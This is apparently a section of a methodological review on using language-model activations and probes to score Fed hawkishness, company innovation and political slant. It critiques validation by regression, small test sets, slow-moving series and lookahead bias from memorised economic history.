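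A more important problem is that the written answers often clustered on a few values. If a model writes "4%" for hundreds of counties, its answers can't rank those counties, even if it assigned substantial probability to 3% for some and to 5% for others. A fairer test would average the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Hazenoot and colleagues did something similar by using the probability of "yes", which makes their comparison of rankings more informative than one based on written answers alone.

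### What activations add to the output

The most direct way to settle the dispute is to measure how much activations add to everything a researcher can learn from the prompt and the output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) did this for a Qwen and a Llama model. Activations raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.029 and 0.060 on multiple-choice questions, but by only 0.002 and 0.004 on a task about whether certain identifiers existed in a database. All four gains were statistically significant, but the identifier task left little room for improvement. For Qwen, knowing only which identifier the question was about gave an AUROC of 0.983.

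Carmichael (2026) found in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal across 14 models. The remaining signal could not be recovered from the output. A probe that detects errors may therefore be detecting mostly, but not only, the model's uncertainty.

The difficulty of a question can also make a probe look better than it is. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used three categories of questions, which the models answered correctly 62%, 33% and 20% of the time. A probe could predict correctness fairly well by recognising the category. Activations improved accuracy by at most about 3 points over baselines that already had this kind of information, which was within the variation between test sets. The paper explains that correctness depends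 on how an answer relates to the world, and a model need not represent that relation. But the model itself determines whether it refuses a question, so its activations must contain that information.

The two economic studies differ in the same way. A sentence from a company report contains nearly everything needed to decide whether it is about governance. But the model may never have learned the share of overdue mortgages in a county, so a probe can only estimate it from whatever the model associates with the place, and some of those associations will be wrong. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. When a false answer came from the same kind of recall as a true one, their activations largely overlapped and standard detectors failed.

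## Correlation with interest rates, company spending and voting records

There is no official record of how hawkish a press conference was. Economists who build a score for it therefore often check whether the score moves with something measured elsewhere, such as the yield on government bonds, which is the annual return investors receive. If the Federal Reserve sounds hawkish, investors should expect higher interest rates, and yields should be higher too. The usual test is a regression,

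$$y_t = \alpha + \beta s_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $s_t$ is the text's score in standard deviations and $y_t$ is the outside measure. The coefficient $\beta$ is the average difference in $y$ between texts whose scores are one standard deviation apart. Dividing it by its standard error gives the t-statistic, and values beyond about 2 in either direction count as significant.

A score that fails this test is probably poor, but passing is weaker evidence than it seems, because any other quantity that rises and falls with yields would also pass.

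### Directions from opposed prompts

LLM-Measure, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2024, was an early attempt to validate concept directions this way. They used a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and no labels. For the Fed, they put each of 64 random passages into two prompts. One defined "hawkish" and ended with "The traits making it sound like hawkish include", and the other did the same for "dovish". For each passage, they took the last layer's activation at the last token of each prompt and subtracted one from the other. They then computed the first principal component of the 64 differences. To score a new text, they put it into a third prompt that defined both words, then projected the resulting activation onto this component.

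Yang and colleagues standardised the differences between the hawkish and dovish prompts before finding the first principal component. This removes the average difference, so the resulting direction need not be close to it. Suppose two passages give differences of (5, 1) and (5, −1). The average is (5, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first principal component is (0, 1), at right angles to the average. The method therefore picks out the main way in which passages vary in their response to the change of prompt. That variation might reflect how hawkish the passages are, but it might also reflect their topic or length, so the outside measures are especially important.

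The table shows the coefficients, with t-statistics in brackets. The earlier methods were a classifier trained on labelled Fed sentences (FOMC-RoBERTa), a word list and a topic model.

| Score and outside measure | Observations | LLM-Measure | Model's own rating | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed hawkishness and 10-year yield | 62 | 0.382 (4.96) | 0.159 (1.78) | 0.252 (2.95) |
| Company innovation and R&D spending | 5,237 | 0.031 (10.15) | 0.035 (11.41) | 0.010 (3.19) |
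| Information overload and votes for a hotel review | 10,000 | −0.044 (−5.70) | 0.024 (3.10) | −0.018 (−2.55) |

Yang and colleagues call the Fed documents minutes in their main results but identify them in their supplement as transcripts of press conferences from 2011 to 2022. A transcript score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 10-year yield 0.38 percentage points higher.

For innovation, asking the model for a rating worked slightly better than using the direction. Both t-statistics are large mainly because there are so many observations. Company size alone explains about 12.3% of the variation in R&D spending, and adding the LLM-Measure score raises this to 14.0%. Because size was the only control, the score may largely reflect industry. Drug and software companies spend heavily on research and probably talk about innovation more than retailers do. The t-statistics are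 probably also too high because each score is a three-year moving average, so consecutive observations for a company share much of the same text.

The model's own ratings of information overload had a positive coefficient, although earlier research had found that overloaded reviews get fewer votes. Yang and colleagues attribute this to measurement error, which is plausible but assumes the earlier finding is correct. When the expected relationship is in doubt, a regression can't show whether the scores are inaccurate or the theory is wrong.

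The direction's clearest advantage over the ratings was its stability when the prompts were reworded. But this comparison was somewhat biased against the ratings. Yang and colleagues generated them at a temperature of 1, where the model chooses its words partly at random, so some ratings would have changed even with the same prompt. Averaging several ratings per text would have shown how much of the instability came from the wording.

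### Learning from changes between meetings

A Fed statement can be hawkish but less hawkish than the one before. If the last statement signalled several rate rises and the new one signals only one, investors may see a dovish shift. *Mind the Shift* (Tang and Yang, 2026) uses this idea to train a score without labels. Its method, Delta-Consistent Scoring, uses 200 statements published from 2003 to 2025 by the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates.

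One prompt asks a frozen model whether a statement is hawkish or dovish. Another shows two consecutive statements and asks whether the newer one is tighter or looser. A linear readout of the last token's activation gives a score $z_t$ for each statement, and a separate readout gives a shift $r_t$ for each pair. Training makes changes in the score match the shifts by minimising

$$L_{\text{delta}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \Big[(z_t - z_{t-1}) - \alpha\tanh(r_t/\tau)\Big]^2,$$

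where $n$ is the number of pairs. The function $\tanh$ keeps extreme shifts between −1 and 1, $\alpha$ is a scale that the method learns, and $\tau$ is fixed in advance. If the score rises from 0.5 to 1.3 and the scaled shift is 0.6, the pair contributes (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04.

A second term discourages undecided scores. It converts $z_t$ into a number between 0 and 1, $s_t = 1/(1+e^{-z_t})$, and penalises values near 0.5:

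$$L_{\text{conf}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\big[s_t\log s_t + (1-s_t)\log(1-s_t)\big], \qquad L = L_{\text{delta}} + \lambda L_{\text{conf}}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of statements and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. After training, 15 hawkish and 15 dovish example sentences determine which end of the scale is hawkish.

As with Contrast-Consistent Search, the formula contains nothing specific to the concept. A score for the length of a statement would satisfy it too, as long as the shift readout gave the change in length. With 199 pairs and 4,096 numbers per activation, the shift readout can reproduce almost any set of changes, so almost any direction for the score can bring the first term to zero. Giving every statement the same extreme score would bring both terms close to zero. The learned direction must therefore depend heavily on the prompts, which already contain a question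 about policy stance, and on where training starts and stops. Tang and Yang used different learning rates, training lengths and values of $\tau$ and $\lambda$ for different models, and they describe no validation set for choosing them.

### The 83 test sentences

Tang and Yang compared the scores with expert labels from a set of Fed sentences that Shah, Paturi and Chava published in 2023. The method reached its best accuracy, 71.1%, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and beat a supervised linear probe in all four models.

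The paper doesn't give the number of test sentences, but every accuracy in its main comparison is a multiple of 1/83. For example, 59/83 is 71.1%. The F1 scores are also consistent with 83 sentences. F1 combines the share of sentences the method labelled hawkish that really are hawkish with the share of hawkish sentences it found. Together, the accuracies and F1 scores suggest that the test contained 44 hawkish and 39 dovish sentences, and a reader can use them to reconstruct the counts below. One accuracy from a separate experiment, 0.5867, isn't a multiple of 1/83.

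| Model | Method | Accuracy | Hawkish right (of 44) | Dovish right (of 39) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always "hawkish" | 53.0% | 44 | 0 |
| Llama, 1 billion | Linear probe | 55.4% | 37 | 9 |
| | Delta-Consistent Scoring | 59.0% | 42 | 7 |
| Qwen, 4 billion | Linear probe | 61.4% | 26 | 25 |
| | Delta-Consistent Scoring | 71.1% | 33 | 26 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Linear probe | 59.0% | 28 | 21 |
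| | Delta-Consistent Scoring | 60.2% | 29 | 21 |
| DeepSeek, 14 billion | Linear probe | 55.4% | 30 | 16 |
| | Delta-Consistent Scoring | 65.1% | 41 | 13 |

With 83 sentences, the margin of error on the best accuracy is about 10 percentage points either way. The method labelled eight more sentences correctly than the probe in two of the models, three more in another, and one more in the larger Llama. With the DeepSeek model, the method labelled about 67 of the 83 sentences hawkish, so it got more of the hawkish sentences right than the probe did but fewer of the dovish ones. The Qwen result is more convincing because the method did at least as well as the probe on both classes.

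F1 is a poor measure here because labelling every sentence hawkish would score 0.693, higher than all four supervised probes (0.619 to 0.667). When the models were prompted directly, four of the eight results had exactly the accuracy and F1 that this labelling would give. These models were probably biased towards the word "Hawkish" regardless of the sentence, and a different threshold might have made their answers useful.

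It is also unclear why the test had only 83 sentences. *FinAnchor* (2026), which uses the same collection, gives the official test set as 496 sentences from minutes, press conferences and speeches. About 48% of the collection is neutral, according to *LabelFusion-TS* (2026), so roughly 250 should remain without the neutral sentences. FOMC-RoBERTa was trained on this collection but got only 43.4% of the 83 right, worse than random guessing, which suggests a problem with the comparison.

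*LabelFusion-TS* also uses a stricter split by date, with sentences up to September 2015 for training and 418 later ones for testing. In a random split, sentences from the same months appear in both sets, so a classifier could learn that talk of a banking crisis usually goes with rate cuts and do well without recognising a dovish argument.

### Slow-moving series

Tang and Yang also scored whole statements. With the DeepSeek model, the scores' rank correlation with consumer price inflation reached 0.62. But when they divided the 23 years into four policy periods, the correlations within the periods were only 0.08, 0.08, 0.35 and 0.20, so most of the 0.62 must come from differences between periods. Within periods, asking the model directly gave an average correlation of 0.24, slightly above the method's 0.18. For producer prices, the method did better (0.27 against 0.18). Tang and Yang emphasise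 that their method's correlations were positive in every period, but with only about 50 meetings in each, 0.08 is indistinguishable from zero.

Another of their experiments shows that such correlations can mean little. When they removed $L_{\text{delta}}$ from training, accuracy on the labelled sentences fell to 47.0%, below chance, but the resulting score still had a rank correlation of 0.38 with inflation, about the same as a count of hawkish and dovish words.

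Inflation and interest rates change slowly, and two slow series often drift in the same direction for years by coincidence. Each new observation then adds little information. If $\varphi_s$ and $\varphi_y$ are the correlations of the two series with their own previous values, $T$ observations are worth roughly

$$T_{\text{eff}} = T\,\frac{1-\varphi_s\varphi_y}{1+\varphi_s\varphi_y}$$

independent ones. Suppose both correlations were 0.9 for the 62 press conferences in the LLM-Measure study. They would be worth 62 × 0.19/1.81, or about 6.5 independent observations. Two unrelated series of this kind would typically have a correlation of around 0.39 in one direction or the other. The measured correlation with the 10-year yield was 0.54, which no longer looks so remarkable. The t-statistic of 4.96 treats all 62 observations as independent. Tang and Yang used standard errors that allow for some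 dependence over time, but these still tend to be too small when a series is very persistent.

A stricter test uses first differences, comparing the change in the score with the change in the outside measure:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \beta\,(s_t - s_{t-1}) + u_t.$$

Suppose a score over six meetings is 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8 and a yield is 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5. Both drift upwards, and their correlation is 0.51. But from one meeting to the next, the score rises by 3 whenever the yield falls by 1, and falls by 1 whenever the yield rises by 3, so their changes have a correlation of −1.

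Delta-Consistent Scoring assumes that investors react to shifts, so first differences would suit it especially well. Tang and Yang instead regressed the level of yields on the level of the score. Their results show that both their method and FOMC-RoBERTa were significantly related to yields at 2, 10 and 20 years, although they describe theirs as the only one that was.

A score can be good even if its changes correlate weakly with changes in interest rates. Each change is the difference between two scores and includes the errors in both, so changes are noisier than levels. Investors also anticipate much of what the Fed will say, and yields should react only to the rest. Economists often isolate this surprise by measuring bond prices in a short window around the announcement. Byun, Fees and colleagues (2026) found in *The Fed's Fine-Tune* that statements give a coarse signal of current policy,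 while press conferences correlate more with future policy. A good score for statements might therefore reveal little about the next rate change.

### Inflation of prices and of birds

When a series changes slowly, a forecast based on its own recent values is a natural baseline. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, used this baseline in an early test of probes on Fed text. They took activations from each layer of FOMC-RoBERTa, reduced them to 128 principal components, and fitted ridge regressions to predict inflation and Treasury yields. They trained each probe on earlier data and used it to predict later data.

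Predictions generally improved towards the later layers, though mostly by small amounts. For most outcomes, the probes had lower average errors than a simple model that used only the outcome's past values, but the results varied so much between test periods that the difference wasn't significant. The activations contained information related to inflation, but there was no clear evidence that the Fed's words were more useful than last month's inflation figure.

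Altmeyer and colleagues then tested the inflation probe on made-up sentences about rising or falling prices and rising or falling numbers of birds. One of the bird sentences was a warning about "drifting into dovelation territory" if the number of doves did not return to target. The probe predicted higher inflation for sentences about rising prices and lower inflation for those about falling prices. It showed the same pattern for the bird sentences, though somewhat less strongly.

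This is a crossed test like those on purpose-built text, and the probe mostly failed it. It seems to have responded more to the wording of increases and decreases, or to phrases typical of central banks, than to consumer prices. Altmeyer and colleagues warn against treating a successful probe as evidence that a model understands the economy. Their test supports that warning well, but it has limits. FOMC-RoBERTa is a small model fine-tuned on Fed sentences, and a larger general-purpose model might better distinguish sentences about birds from sentences about prices. They also measured each prediction against the average prediction for random noise. For a linear probe, that average is its constant term, so ordinary sentences about neither prices nor birds would have been a more useful baseline.

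### Lawmakers and news outlets

Voting records avoid the problem of slow-moving series because researchers can compare hundreds of politicians at a single point in time. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) uses DW-NOMINATE scores, which political scientists compute from lawmakers' votes. The scores run from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

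Researchers prompted three 7-billion-parameter models to write a statement by each of 552 politicians, made up of the members of the 2019–2021 Congress and the president. Each layer of a model has several parallel attention units called heads, and Llama 2 has 1,024 heads in total. The researchers fitted a ridge regression to the output of each head to predict the politicians' scores. On politicians left out of training, the best head in each model reached a rank correlation of 0.85 to 0.86. Averaging the predictions of the best 32 heads raised this to between 0.86 and 0.89. With shuffled scores the correlation was about 0.15, probably because the best of so many heads will correlate well partly by chance. Nonlinear probes did no better overall.

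Party membership alone would give correlations almost as high as these. If the parties are equally large and every Republican is more conservative than every Democrat, which is nearly true of recent Congresses, scoring Republicans 1 and Democrats 0 gives a rank correlation of $\sqrt{3}/2$, or about 0.87, with the true order. The correlation within each party would better test whether the probes place politicians along a scale.

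Kim and colleagues also raise the concern that the models might have memorised the DW-NOMINATE scores, since the scores are public and the prompt contains little besides a name. To test this, they asked each model for a statement from each of 400 news outlets and applied the same probes without retraining. They then compared the predictions with ratings by Ad Fontes Media, which has politically balanced panels judge individual articles. The rank correlations were 0.80, 0.76 and 0.72.

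Memorised voting scores can't explain this result, because news outlets don't have any. The result is good evidence of a shared direction for left and right. But the prompt again supplies only a name, and the model may have read many times that an outlet is conservative. Scoring the political slant of an unfamiliar article is a different task, for which Kim and colleagues give only examples, such as a probe that scored "immigration can cause problems" as conservative while the model was writing an essay.

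The researchers also added the probe directions to the models' activations while the models wrote essays about nine issues, including abortion and gun control. The essays' political slant shifted as intended on every issue, though more reliably on some than on others. This suggests that the directions can influence what the models write.

### Outcomes the model has already seen

For lawmakers, the researchers deliberately chose a Congress that was covered in the models' training data. In studies of interest rates or company spending, such coverage is a serious problem because it can cause lookahead bias, which occurs when a score for a past text uses information from after the text was written. For example, a model trained in 2023 has seen text about the 2008 financial crisis in its training data, and this may affect how it processes a Fed statement from 2007.

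Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, showed how much economic history a model can recall. GPT-4o could often give unemployment rates from before its training cutoff accurate to a tenth of a percentage point. They also asked it whether quarterly GDP growth had exceeded 2.5%, and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for the years before 2010 and 98.0% for those between then and its training cutoff. Its accuracy fell to 40% only for quarters after that cutoff, so the instruction had no visible effect.

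Removing names and dates from a text may not prevent a model from recognizing its source. GPT-4o correctly identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the quarter from an earnings call in which researchers had masked names, numbers, places and dates.

Memorisation is a problem for activations as well as written answers. Lopez-Lira and colleagues embedded unfinished sentences such as "In Q4 2020, the earliest estimate of the US GDP growth rate was", which contain a date but no figure. Regressions on these vectors could predict inflation and unemployment. Buckmann and colleagues found similar results for counties and companies. However, unemployment changes slowly, so a regression might partly succeed by giving similar predictions for nearby dates, even if the vectors contain no memorised figures.

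Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that performance on text from the training period can't separate skill from memory. A researcher wants to know what the model would have output if its training had ended when the text appeared, but only the fully trained model exists. They suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. The answer wouldn't change for the name of a company's chief executive, but it might for the sentiment of a 2007 article about housing. Hawkishness probably falls in between. The words "raise rates" mean the same either way, but someone who knows that inflation later surged may read a relaxed statement as more dovish.

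A milder version of the problem could affect even a same-day comparison with yields. If a model recognises that a statement comes from 2006, it may also associate that year with high interest rates, so the activation could reflect the level of rates separately from the statement's tone. Nearly all the press conferences in the LLM-Measure study date from before the September 2022 cutoff that Kim and colleagues give for Llama 2. Researchers could test for this by reversing the stance of old statements while keeping all other clues to the period. If the scores hardly change, they mostly reflect the date.

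### Testing for memory

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, propose a test that needs no retraining. They give a Llama model with 70 billion parameters only a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model can also answer "unknown". The probability it assigns to "up" or "down" together measures how much it seems to remember:

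$$\text{LAP} = P_{\text{up}} + P_{\text{down}}.$$

In July 2020, Kodak's shares rose sharply after the company announced a government loan to make drug ingredients. The model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999 when given only the company's name, ticker and the date.

They then check whether forecasts made from actual text work better where the model remembers more. If $\hat\mu$ is the forecast and $Y$ the outcome, they estimate

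$$Y = \beta_1\hat\mu + \beta_2\,\text{LAP} + \beta_3\,(\text{LAP}\times\hat\mu) + \epsilon.$$

A positive $\beta_3$ suggests that memory is improving the forecasts. In one test, the model classified 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad for a company's shares. Each step up in category was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. A one-standard-deviation increase in LAP strengthened this relationship by 0.067 points, or about a third.

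The other test used the model to predict from earnings calls whether companies would increase their capital spending two quarters later. The same increase in LAP strengthened the relationship by about 12%, which was barely significant (t = 2.01). The model seemed to have memorized much less about capital spending, with LAP below 0.2 for 96% of observations.

Another explanation for a positive $\beta_3$ is that big news is both easier to interpret and more widely reported. The Kodak headline would probably have looked good to a model that had never seen the outcome. Gao and colleagues point out that the interaction loses significance after the training cutoff, but LAP was then below 0.0001 for every observation, which leaves almost no variation for estimating an interaction. The collapse of LAP at the cutoff is strong evidence that it measures memory, and the disappearance of the interaction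 adds little to this. *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (He, 2026) identifies the open question as how much of the apparent predictability contamination explains.

The same regression would work with a probe's score in place of $\hat\mu$. For the Fed, the memory question could be whether the 10-year yield rose on a given date. Another approach is to give a model a false date and see whether its forecast changes. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) designed two "fake date" tests for macroeconomic forecasts, and none of the models they tried passed the first.

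### Text from after the cutoff

The cleanest test uses a fixed probe on text and outcomes from after the model's training ended. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) goes further for forecasts, collecting them before the official figures are published. If a probe's correlation with yields held on new text, memorised outcomes couldn't explain it, but slow drift still could, so researchers would also need to use changes rather than levels. Using changes isn't enough on old text, because a model can memorise that yields jumped on a particular day.

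The Fed publishes only about eight statements a year. With two years of new statements, even a correlation of 0.49 between changes would not be significant at the usual 5% level. Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn that in samples this small, skill and undetected memorization can look the same. A null result would be equally uninformative. Adding other central banks would help, although their decisions often respond to the same events.

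Company data are more promising. Gao and colleagues assembled 6,744 earnings calls from three quarters for their post-cutoff test. Within a year, researchers could test a probe for innovation or planned investment on thousands of new calls and compare companies within each industry.

For older text, researchers can use models trained only on documents written before a given date. Gao and colleagues describe one with 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of such text. A probe on that kind of model couldn't use later outcomes, but an index covering many years would need a different version of the model for each period. Each version would need its own direction, and researchers would have to put the scores on a common scale, perhaps by having every version score the same sentences.
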